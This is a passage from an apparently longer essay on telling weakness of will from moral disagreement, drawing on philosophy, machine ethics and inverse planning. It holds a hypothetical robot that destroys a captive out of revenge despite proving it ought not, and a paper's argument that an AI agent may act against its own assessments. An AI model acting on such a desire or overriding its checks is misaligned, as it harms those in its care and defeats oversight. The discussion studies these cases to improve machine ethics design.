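Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had been using the term "weakness of will" for the wrong thing. In his account, a weak-willed person makes a resolution, which is an intention formed partly to resist desires she expects to have, and later revises it when she should not. He reserves the word "akrasia" for acting against one's better judgment, which he treats as a separate failing.

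The two failings can occur separately. Suppose the physician resolves on Sunday to report on Monday, because she knows she will be frightened by then. On Monday she reconsiders, persuades herself that her colleague has probably stopped, and says nothing. Her silence now agrees with her judgment, so she isn't akratic, but by Holton's account she is weak-willed. Another physician thinks all day that she ought to call the hotline, but never resolves to call and doesn't. She is akratic but, by Holton's account, not weak-willed, because she had no resolution to break.

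An observer that knew only what each physician believed when she acted would therefore miss the weakness of the one who broke her resolution. It would see someone who thought silence was acceptable and stayed silent, which looks like moral disagreement or a factual mistake. To recognize the weakness, the observer needs a record of what she had planned and why, and it has to decide whether she *should* have kept to the plan. If she learned on Monday morning that investigators already had the bills, dropping the plan was sensible. That judgment depends on a standard of reasonableness, and an observer that applies its own may find weakness where she sees a change of mind. Economists call some such reversals time-inconsistent preferences, a more neutral term that leaves open whether Sunday's preference or Monday's was better.

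### The amoralist

The physician who knows the rule and doesn't care about it resembles what philosophers call an amoralist, someone who grants that an act is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. Hare would say that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas and has made no moral judgment. An extreme externalist would accept that she has made one, since on that view moral judgments motivate only people who care about morality.

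Davidson's principles allow a simpler treatment, because they concern what is better overall and not what is morally right. The amoralist can judge that silence is wrong but better all things considered. She is like Jimmy, who knew that the cereal was healthier than his mousse and had no reason to feel torn. Her action matches her judgment of what is better overall, so she isn't weak-willed, and nobody has to deny that she understands what "wrong" means.

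An observer should therefore be careful about which judgment it asks for. The frightened physician and the amoralist would both answer yes to "Was it wrong to keep quiet?" Asking "All things considered, was it the best thing to do?" might separate them, if both answer honestly, because the physician would say no and the amoralist would say yes. Similarly, the observer can't conclude that someone was weak-willed just because she broke a moral rule she accepts, since she may give morality less weight than the observer assumed.

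### Failure of belief and failure of will

Most of these accounts try to explain all weakness of will in one way. Thero (2024), in *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, argues that there are two kinds, which differ in whether the agent still has access to her normal belief when she acts.

In what he calls *Greek* akrasia, the agent normally believes that she ought to do something, but a contrary desire interferes with that belief just as she acts. The desire may lead her to believe that the act isn't obligatory or best after all, give her the false belief that she can both do it and satisfy the desire, or cut off her access to the belief that she ought to do it.

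Thero finds the last of these in Aristotle, who explained action by a *practical syllogism*, a chain of reasoning that ends in an action, not just a belief. The physician might reason that fraud should be reported and these bills are fraudulent, and so make a report. She might also reason that she should avoid danger, and so stay silent. In a weak-willed person, the chain leading to the right act stops partway, while the other continues to its end. Thomas Aquinas adopted this account but put more weight on attention. He thought desire grows until the agent has little or no attention left for what she ought to do. On his view, her main fault is failing to stop the desire from growing earlier, when she still could.

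In *Augustinian* akrasia, the agent's will fails even though she knows as she acts that another act would be better and that she is ruling it out. Thero's example is Augustine's story of stealing pears from a neighbour's tree as a young man, knowing it was wicked. The example is slightly awkward because Augustine says that the wickedness was part of the pleasure. The frightened physician takes no pleasure in the wrongness of her silence, and would be relieved if someone convinced her that it was fine.

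Greek akrasia is the harder kind for an observer to recognise because, at the moment of action, it looks like disagreement or a factual mistake. A physician whose fear makes her think that reporting isn't her duty will sound like someone who disagrees with the rule. If her fear makes her think that she can keep quiet now and still report in time, she will seem to have the facts wrong. Some physicians told DesRoches and colleagues that they had left an unfit colleague for someone else to deal with. Some of them may have believed that someone else would act because it was convenient to believe it, but the survey could not show how many. To find out, an observer would have to learn whether the belief appeared and disappeared with the desire.

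Thero holds that every akratic act is of exactly one kind, since the agent either is or isn't aware while acting that the act is faulty. This seems too sharp a division, because on Aquinas's account attention fades by degrees, so an agent could be half aware. Davidson's physician is also hard to classify. She keeps her judgment that the reasons favour reporting, which seems Augustinian, but she also forms a new judgment that silence is better, which seems Greek.

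### A robot that takes revenge

Ten years earlier, Thero had worked on a version of akrasia for machines. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) argue that no robot could suffer from real akrasia, because only persons have the right kind of consciousness. But they think a badly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual" version, which would be dangerous in war. For example, a robot might know it ought not to execute prisoners in revenge and do it anyway.

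Their definition has eight conditions, which Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) reproduce in their lecture slides, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. Here $a_o$ is the obligatory act and $a_f$ is the forbidden one. The right-hand column simplifies the formal version by leaving out most of the agents and times.

| | Condition | In the logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent believes that it ought to do $a_o$ | $B(O(a_o))$ |
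| 2 | It desires to do $a_f$ | $D(a_f)$ |
| 3 | Doing $a_f$ entails not doing $a_o$ | $a_f \Rightarrow \neg a_o$ |
| 4 | The agent knows this | $K(a_f \Rightarrow \neg a_o)$ |
| 5 | When it does $a_f$, its desire to do so overrides its belief that it ought to do $a_o$ | $I(a_f) \wedge \neg I(a_o)$ |
| 6 | It does $a_f$ | $a_f$ |
| 7 | The act results from the desire | $a_f$ follows from the robot's premises with $D(a_f)$ among them, and does not follow without it |
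| 8 | Later, it believes that it ought to have done $a_o$ instead | $B_{\text{later}}(O(a_o))$ |

The logic is the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, which combines a standard way of reasoning about events over time with operators for mental states and duties. Written in full, each operator names an agent and a time. $B(a, t, \varphi)$ means that agent $a$ believes $\varphi$ at time $t$, and $K$, $D$ and $I$ do the same for knowledge, desire and intention. The obligation operator also takes a condition, so $O(a, t, \varphi, \gamma)$ means that, under condition $\varphi$, agent $a$ is obliged to bring about $\gamma$. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), which uses the same logic, explains that an "ought" without a condition leads to contradictions.

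One such contradiction is Chisholm's paradox, and it matters here because it arises when people fail in their duties. Suppose the following four statements are true:

- The physician ought to report.
- It ought to be that, if she reports, she tells her colleague that she has.
- If she does not report, she ought not to tell him that she has.
- She does not report.

In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, the first two statements imply that she ought to tell him, and the last two imply that she ought not to. But under that logic, nobody can have contradictory obligations. Attaching each duty to its condition is one way to separate the duties that apply after a failure from the duty she failed to fulfil.

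For the demonstration, Bringsjord and colleagues used a small humanoid Nao robot, which they named Robert. In their story, enemy machines called sparkbots have knocked Robert over and damaged him, and they assume that this left him with a lasting desire to destroy any sparkbot he can. Its strength can range from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible). Robert has orders to detain sparkbots without harming them. In one sequence, he catches a sparkbot and proves to himself that he ought not to destroy it, but destroys it anyway out of a desire for revenge. In the other, he resists the same desire because a layered ethical reasoning system, connected at the level of his operating system, controls his actions.

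Bringsjord and colleagues trace the robot Robert's vengefulness to how it was built, since nobody programs a robot to be vengeful on purpose. Robert began as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and its handlers later added a module for managing detainees. The self-defence module caused no problems by itself, and the handlers believed the new one was safe too.

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) describes a similar failure in a robot that looks after patients. One module obliges the robot to take care of a patient's needs, and another contains the fact that the patient needs money. The robot therefore has to get money to give him. The only way it can find is selling drugs, which is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes a check for conflicts when tested alone, and an automated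 theorem prover finds the contradiction only when it checks everything together. This is a good argument for checking whole systems. But the robot isn't akratic by the eight conditions, because a duty pushes it towards the crime, not a desire. An observer that classed it as weak-willed would miss the conflict between two of its obligations.

### What does "override" mean?

The fifth condition, which Bringsjord and colleagues call "humbling", is the one that is supposed to make the act weak. They write that people usually feel a surge of emotion at the moment of defeat. The researchers have no hope of capturing this emotion in logic, so they treat overriding as purely mechanical.

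They formalise the outcome of the struggle. The robot intends the forbidden act and does not intend the obligatory one. The seventh condition adds that the act depends on the desire, so without the desire among the robot's premises, the act no longer follows. This is a clear test for a program, because an engineer can edit the premises and run it again. But the definition doesn't explain how a desire defeats a belief. It rates the strength of the desire from 1 to 5, but has no matching scale for duty and no rule for comparing the two. And if the desire reaches 5 and really is irresistible, the usual philosophical definition would class the robot as compelled, like Hare's Medea, rather than weak-willed.

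The amoralist seems to meet all eight conditions too. She believes that she ought to report, desires a quiet life, and knows that she can't have both. She intends to stay silent and does so because of that desire. Bringsjord and Giancola label the eighth condition "Regret", which ought to exclude her, but it requires only a later belief that she ought to have acted differently. She has believed that all along, and it doesn't bother her. To distinguish her from the frightened physician, the definition would have to require either regret itself or a desire to do the right thing that was overridden.

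In Thero's 2024 definition of Augustinian akrasia, the agent's desire to do the faulty act overrides her desire to do the obligatory one, whereas in the earlier paper a desire overrode a belief. A conflict between two desires is easier to understand and quantify. The amoralist no longer qualifies, because she has no desire to do the obligatory act. But the definition now assumes that the agent wants to do what she thinks she ought to, which is close to Davidson's P2 and needs its own explanation.

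There is a more serious difficulty in the logic's rules of inference. One of them leads from recognised obligation to intention. In simplified form,

$$\frac{B(\varphi) \qquad B(O(\varphi, a_o)) \qquad O(\varphi, a_o)}{K(I(a_o))}$$

If an agent believes that the condition for a duty holds, believes that it has the duty under that condition, and really does have it, then the agent knows that it intends to do its duty. Whatever an agent knows is true, so it does intend to do its duty. Under another rule, an agent that intends an act perceives itself doing it, so the act happens. This path from "I ought" through an inner commitment to the act is much like Hare's.

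Robert has a duty to hold the prisoner unharmed, he has proved it to himself, and he knows that the situation calls for it. By the rule, he therefore intends to hold the prisoner unharmed, but under the fifth condition he doesn't. These contradict each other, so if the rule has no exceptions, a robot can't recognise a real duty and fail through weakness without contradiction.

The definition might still fit a robot whose premises become inconsistent when someone adds the desire. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including each formula in the table. The robot could therefore pass all eight tests, because the forbidden act would follow with the desire but not without it. This fits Bringsjord and colleagues' suggestion that akratic-seeming behaviour comes from bad engineering. But it describes a faulty program rather than the frightened physician, whose beliefs about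 her duty may be consistent.

A better repair would allow exceptions to the rule, so that a recognised duty produces an intention unless some desire is strong enough to prevent it. The designers would then have to specify how strong the desire must be, which would supply the theory of overriding that the definition lacks. An observer could apply the same idea to people by assuming that each person has a point at which fear overrides duty.

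The rule as it stands permits one kind of weakness. It applies only if the agent really has the duty, so a robot could consistently act against a duty it merely believes it has. Philosophers call the human version *inverse akrasia*, in which someone acts against her judgment and does the right thing. For example, a physician whose teachers convinced her that she owes her colleagues silence might report a colleague's fraud because she can't bear the thought of the patients it will harm, and afterwards believe that she was weak. According to *Weakness of Will*, Audi and Alison McIntyre both argue that such an act can be rational on balance, because a person may respond to reasons she overlooked when forming her considered judgment.

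*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) makes a similar argument about the beliefs of AI agents. Epistemic akrasia means holding on to a conclusion while judging that one's own evidence doesn't support it. The paper describes an agent in which one process keeps conclusions and another assesses them. If the first process is better informed, requiring the agent to defer to its own assessments would make it worse at handling its conclusions.

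One objection is that such an agent succeeds by luck, since it would ignore a correct assessment as readily as a mistaken one. The paper replies that the agent does not ignore its assessments indiscriminately, and that anyone who thinks these assessments should be able to veto its actions has to explain how this would make the agent more competent. The example shows only that such agents are possible, not how common they are. But when an agent acts against its own view of what it should do, an observer can't assume that the mistake is in the action.

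## Can values be inferred from choices that fall short of them?

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's program could judge Little John by his own beliefs only because the programmers had entered those beliefs. An observer has little more than a stranger's behaviour to go on. The usual way to infer beliefs and values from behaviour is *inverse planning*. The observer starts with a model of how people choose, then works out which beliefs and values would make the model produce the observed choices. People seem to do something similar. Anyone who sees a woman walk past two open cafés to a third will guess that she prefers the third and knows it is there.

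The calculation needs a *prior*, which is the probability of each possible set of values before the observer has seen anything. It also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each action for someone with those values. In the most common choice model, an action becomes exponentially more likely as its expected utility rises:

$$P(a \mid U) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha\,EU(a')}}$$

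The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she approaches perfect choice. Researchers call this the softmax or Boltzmann model. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each set of values once the observer has seen the actions $a_1$ to $a_n$:

$$P(U \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(U)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid U)$$

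A closely related method from machine learning, *inverse reinforcement learning*, describes the agent's values with a *reward function*, which plays the same role as utility.

### How a lapse becomes a preference

The softmax model allows for mistakes, but only random ones. Suppose the observer considers two possible physicians, one who values reporting the fraud a point more than silence and one who values silence a point more. With $\alpha$ at 2, the first will stay silent 12 percent of the time and the second 88 percent. One silence therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second physician by about 7.4. If a real physician learns of three frauds and stays silent each time, an observer that began with even odds will put the odds that she prefers silence at about 400 to 1.

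If she was frightened each time, the observer is almost certain of a wrong conclusion. The model treats each lapse as an independent random error, but fear recurs whenever the situation does. Assuming more noise only delays the wrong conclusion. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the observer needs thirty silences to become that certain, and it also learns ten times more slowly from people who do act on their values.

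*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

The assumption of near-optimal choice is still standard. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call it a big limitation and study an observer that watches someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review comparing inverse reinforcement learning with a similar method from economics, finds relatively little work on people who choose imperfectly.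 It is often unclear whether such people cannot find the best option or have irrational beliefs. The review cites one study that traced professional tennis players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and his coauthors addressed this by letting the observer consider agents who differ in more than their values. Each hypothetical agent has a utility function, a set of beliefs, a level of noise and a degree of impatience. The observer computes a joint posterior over all of these, so it can treat a strange choice as evidence of a false belief or a strong temptation, not only of an unusual preference.

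For false beliefs, the agent's expected utility depends on the world as she believes it to be. For temptation, Evans and colleagues use *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for only a fraction of its full utility:

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

The constant $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. If $k$ is 1 and delays are measured in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so she takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, she will change her mind and take the $100.

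The same formula can describe a physician who keeps putting off a report. Suppose reporting causes her 10 points of distress that day and brings 16 points of relief the day after, while silence is worth zero. Without discounting, reporting is worth 6 points, so she should do it. With $k$ at 1, reporting today is worth $-10 + 16/2 = -2$, and reporting tomorrow is worth $-10/2 + 16/3$, or about 0.3, so she decides to report tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, and she puts it off again.

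Her response depends on whether she expects this to happen. Evans and colleagues call an agent *naive* if she expects her future self to weigh things as she does now, and *sophisticated* if she predicts her own reversals. Every evening, the naive physician sincerely plans to report, but she never does. The sophisticated physician knows she won't follow through tomorrow unless something holds her to it, so she might give the invoices to a friend tonight and ask the friend to send them in.

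In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice and Beth choose where to have lunch on a small grid with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice takes the shortest route to the Cafe, which passes one of the Donut Stores, and goes in there instead. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to her starting point, and if she had only wanted the Cafe, she would have kept walking. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the Cafe that avoids the donuts.

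The program infers from Alice's path that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the Cafe more than the Donut Store, since she set out for the Cafe, but not much more, since she gave in. If the Noodle Shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew that, another possible explanation for her detour is that she was on her way to eat noodles.

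In a third case, the same agent eats at the Donut Store twice and once takes Beth's detour to eat at the Cafe. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the Cafe, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. An observer that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and has to dismiss the Cafe visit as noise.

### Do people draw the same conclusions?

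Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check their program's inferences against, so they compared them with people's, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In their first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested the agent preferred the Cafe, then either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew the agent had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

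In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing any earlier trips or knowing what the agent knew. This time, both the people and the program favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of values within which temptation predicts these paths, since the Cafe has to be better than the donuts but not too much better. Similarly, an observer of the silent physician will usually need more specific evidence to infer weakness than to infer disagreement, because weakness is the more specific hypothesis.

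The third experiment used the three lunches. Of 50 people, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the Cafe, with a reported margin of 7 points either way. That is close to the program's 0.59 but also compatible with an even split. It does suggest that people were not simply counting visits, since a count would have favoured the donuts two to one.

All three experiments test whether the program reasons like people, but people could be wrong about each other in the same way as the program. One of the priorities Evans and colleagues list for further work is finding a better standard than human judgment.

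Alice's weakness of will is also debatable. At the door of the Donut Store, the discounted value of a donut is higher than that of lunch at the Cafe. If her judgment follows the discounted value, she has changed her mind and resembles Holton's person who drops a resolution too easily. If it follows the undiscounted value, she thinks she is making a mistake as she orders, as Bratman's Sam does with his wine. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as what the agent really prefers. This is sensible for someone who regrets her donuts, but it is an assumption, and the formula would predict the same behaviour without it.

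### Plans that go wrong

People also fail to get what they want because they plan badly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, introduced a way to infer goals from failed plans. Their agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on that partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As it sees new actions, it extends the guesses and gives more weight to those that fit. It therefore doesn't have to work out the perfect plan for every possible goal in advance, which is impractical for all but simple problems.

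Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the model to distinguish mistakes at three levels:

- **Goals.** An agent who is spelling a word with lettered blocks briefly has the wrong spelling in mind, and stacks "paer" for "pear".
- **Plans.** An agent locks herself out because she didn't think about her keys before she left.
- **Actions.** An agent has the right plan but drops a block or walks a step too far.

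In one of their tests, an agent in a maze wants a red gem behind two locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent uses a key on the first door without collecting the others, then gets stuck at the second. People who watched this recognised the true goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never get there. The program that allows for bad planning also inferred the correct goal. The softmax model instead assigned less probability to the red gem at that point and more to a yellow one, because the agent could now reach only the yellow gem without a key. An agent who plans perfectly would not have wasted the key, so the softmax model treats the waste as evidence of a different goal.

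Across 16 such animations, the full program's answers correlated at 0.87 with the average answers of 18 people. Simpler models did slightly better than the full program when the agent had only slipped in carrying out its plan, but much worse when the plan itself was bad.

A physician could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose she confronts her colleague about his fraud, hoping he will confess, and he destroys the records that night, leaving her with nothing to report. An observer that assumes she plans well might conclude that she warned him because she wanted to protect him. One that allows for short-sighted plans could recognise that she was trying to stop him.

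None of these three kinds of mistake is weakness of will, because the agent in the maze wants the red gem the whole time and no other desire pulls her away from it. To cover both mistakes and weakness of will, an observer would need a model with a limited planner and a competing temptation.

With each addition, the observer has more unknowns to estimate from the same behaviour. Researchers often keep this manageable by assuming that some of them are already known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers biases in what simulated drivers pay attention to, but assumes that the observer already knows what the drivers value. Estimating values and biases together is much harder, and the paper leaves it to future work. There are proofs that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

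### The silent physician in numbers

A small example shows how this reasoning could apply to moral disagreement and weakness of will. All the probabilities in it are invented.

An observer considers only two explanations for the physician's silence, disagreement and weakness, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If she disagrees with the rule about reporting, she will almost certainly stay silent, so the observer gives silence a probability of 0.9. If she agrees with the rule but is afraid, she may still report, so the observer gives silence a probability of 0.6. When she stays silent, the probability that she disagrees rises from 0.5 to $0.45/(0.45+0.30) = 0.60$.

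At the next staff meeting, the physician asks the hospital to adopt a rule that would force her to report such cases. Someone who thinks reporting is wrong would hardly ever do this, so the observer gives it a probability of 0.05. Someone who agrees with the rule but knows she will be afraid again might well do it, just as Beth took the long way round to avoid the donuts. The observer gives this a probability of 0.4.

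| What the observer sees | Probability if she disagrees | Probability if she is weak | Disagreement afterwards | Weakness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She stays silent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| She asks for a binding rule | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Her silence barely changed the observer's view because it was to be expected under both explanations. Her request for a rule is far more informative because it is eight times as likely if she is weak-willed as it is if she disagrees. If she had not asked, the probability of disagreement would have risen only from 0.60 to 0.70, because many weak-willed people never ask for such help, and a naive one wouldn't see that she needed it.

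The result depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a physician who disagrees would ask for the rule. If the observer raises it to 0.2 because such a physician might want to impress the hospital's managers, the probability of weakness falls from 0.84 to 0.57. The observer also considers no explanations besides weakness and disagreement. A physician who thinks reporting is admirable but beyond her duty might welcome a rule that made her do it, and this observer would call her weak.

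### Finding the candidate explanations

In that example, somebody had to decide which explanations to consider. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this. The system reads a story, picks out what happened, and proposes the smallest set of mental states that could answer a question about a character. The language model generates a few possibilities for each mental state and estimates the probabilities that connect them. An ordinary Bayesian calculation then gives the answer. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or an earlier moment in the story.

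In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The system's initial model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of only 0.5 that she thinks the roses are fresh. The system then adds her goal and the fact that she is using the roses. Over five sets of questions like this, the system was right 80.9 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the language model inside it, was right 63.4 percent of the time on its own. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may differ for newer ones.

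The system could probably not identify a frightened physician as weak-willed. It can add only goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other agents' minds, and it assumes that people act rationally on them. It would have to explain her silence by a false belief or by a goal such as protecting her career. The system also scores models higher when they give confident answers, with a small penalty for complexity. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop, but an answer can be confident because the model leaves out the right explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes fails to identify a relevant mental state.

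### Spite and competition

A physician who does report her colleague may have motives other than concern for patients, such as wanting to hurt him or get ahead of him. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025, revised 2026) studied how people infer motives like these from simple choices about points. In the game, one player chooses between two options, each giving 1 to 5 points to the chooser and 1 to 5 to another player, who has no say. There are 625 possible versions of this choice.

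Their model of an observer is a form of inverse planning. It assigns probabilities to how much the chooser cares about her own points, the other player's points and the gap between them, and updates these probabilities after every choice. A single choice is usually weak evidence of what she cares about. For example, if one option is better for both players, a generous person and a selfish one will both take it.

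In the first experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four computer players with fixed values. Stanley and his coauthors compared their model with more than 15,000 others in which the observer sorts people into a few types, such as good and evil. They gave each model an error score based on how badly it predicted people's answers. Their model scored 5,811, the best model with types scored about 8,470, and random guessing scored about 13,270. People seem to place others on a scale of generosity rather than sort them into types, at least when they can watch consistent players for a long time.

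In the second experiment, 73 students played one another and took turns choosing and predicting. Stanley and colleagues tested 526 formulas for what the choosers valued. The best formula gives separate weights to the chooser's own points, the other player's points, being behind and being ahead. A negative weight on the other player's points indicates *spite*, or pleasure in the other's loss. Pleasure in being ahead indicates competitiveness.

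These are hard to tell apart. Let $x$ be the chooser's points and $y$ the other player's. A competitive person might value her own points and also her lead, which gives

$$x + (x - y) = 2x - y$$

A spiteful person might care about her own points twice as much as she dislikes the other player's, which also gives $2x - y$. She and the competitive person would make the same choices in every version of the game. Stanley and colleagues recognise the problem and say that separate weights for being ahead and being behind solve it. Those weights aren't enough by themselves, because a competitive person who hates being behind as much as she loves being ahead still values every option at $2x - y$. Their best formula can distinguish competitiveness from spite because it also has exponents, which let the pleasure of a lead grow at a different rate from the pleasure of someone else's loss.

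The separation therefore depends on fine details of how people respond to large and small amounts. When Stanley and colleagues simulated players with known values, their method recovered the weight on the other player's points well, with a correlation of 0.86 between true and estimated values. The correlation was 0.60 for the weight on being ahead, and below 0.4 for two of the three exponents. In the real data, a third of the choosers had a negative weight on the other player's points. Stanley and colleagues take this as evidence that spite is more common than earlier studies found. Some of this apparent spite could be strategic, since players knew they might meet again and could gain from punishing each other.

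An observer's prior can also be wrong if it comes from what people believe about each other. The students expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers on average minded being ahead more.

### How close are they?

How people act also depends on their relationship. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added this to inverse planning and tested the result in six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. In one story, two people at a food truck can walk away, fetch a knife and divide a burrito, or take bites from the same one. Three things affect their choice: how much they want the food, how much effort it takes to get a knife, and how uncomfortable it is to share. The model calculates the discomfort as

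$$\text{discomfort} = \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

Here risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, $I$ is how intimate their relationship is, from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. With a risk of 0.8 and $\gamma$ at 1, sharing bites causes a discomfort of 0.72 for new acquaintances with an intimacy of 0.1, but only 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9.

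If two acquaintances bite from the same burrito despite the discomfort, an observer should infer that they were very hungry or that the knives were far away. An observer who doesn't know a pair's relationship should infer from the same choice that they are probably close, but with less confidence if they were starving. People's judgments followed this pattern. When people knew the relationship and inferred desire, and sometimes effort, the model's predictions correlated at 0.991 with their average judgments. When they knew how much the pair wanted the food and inferred the relationship, and sometimes effort, the correlation was 0.987. For other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret, it was 0.988. A version of the model without the discomfort term could not reproduce the effect of relationships.

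These correlations are impressive, but they are averages over many people, and the reported results include an adjustment that Chen and colleagues made after seeing their original model's errors. The characters are also fictional, so the experiments show that the model predicts what people infer, not that the inferences are true.

An observer could apply the same reasoning to the physician. Suppose she tells a colleague about the false bills. If the colleague is a close friend, the observer learns little about how much the bills trouble her. If she hardly knows the colleague, the conversation was probably uncomfortable, which suggests that she badly wanted advice or help.

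Chen and colleagues model what people want separately from the effort and discomfort of getting it. They stress that intimacy is different from concern for someone's welfare, since coworkers can care a lot about each other's success and still be formal with each other. They don't test whether an observer can tell concern for one person from kindness in general. To find out whether the physician kept quiet for the sake of this colleague or would do so for anyone, an observer would have to see what she does about fraud by a doctor she has never met.

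## When can behaviour not separate different values from failure to act on them?

Evans and colleagues' program could treat Alice's donut as a lapse because its programmers had built in the assumption that people sometimes give in to temptation. Without that assumption, an observer must use the same behaviour to infer both the agent's reward function and her *planner*, the process that turns her values into actions, including any fears, biases and blind spots. A physician who keeps quiet about a fraud may have unusual values and a sound planner, or ordinary values and a planner in which fear overrides them.

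Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot tell different values from failure to act on them by behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

### One policy, many explanations

Their proof gives the observer every advantage. It already knows the agent's whole *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her longer can teach it nothing. A planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her conduct if

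$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The observer therefore cannot rule out any set of values.

Suppose a physician keeps quiet when a report would carry her name, and reports when it would be anonymous. At least four pairs produce this policy:

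| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Silence when named, reporting when anonymous | Always takes the best option |
| Reporting when named, silence when anonymous | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
| Reporting in both cases | Takes the best option unless she is afraid |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to take any policy $\pi$ and build from it the rational agent, the anti-rational agent and the agent that values nothing. The rational agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else. The anti-rational agent has the same reward with its sign reversed, and seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest. All four pairs make the same predictions about every situation, so no observation could favour the frightened physician in the last row, even though most people would choose her.

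This is a serious problem for a machine meant to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result showing that, whatever the machine does, some set of values fits everything it has seen, and under those values its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue in three steps:

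1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the rational, anti-rational and value-free pairs from it with a little more code. So these pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. The pair that people would call reasonable has to contain more than the policy, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. So it is probably more complex.

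An observer that prefers simplicity will therefore tend to pick one of the absurd pairs.

The third step is a plausible conjecture. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those buyers would have to include how far the digits distorted each price, which the prices alone do not show. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If that is right, a judgement that the physician was weak partly reflects the culture of the person making it.

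Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot tell the reasonable pair from its mirror image. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed pair adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. In the physician's case, the reversed pair describes someone who wants the fraud to continue and is bad at getting what she wants.

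The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is one character long, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

People often agree when they judge someone's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and a machine would need some of them too.

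### The dissenter and the frightened conformist

Assuming that people usually try to do what they value, and are not hopeless at it, quickly rules out the absurd pairs of values and ways of acting on them. The assumption is much less useful for telling moral disagreement from weakness of will, because both are ordinary.

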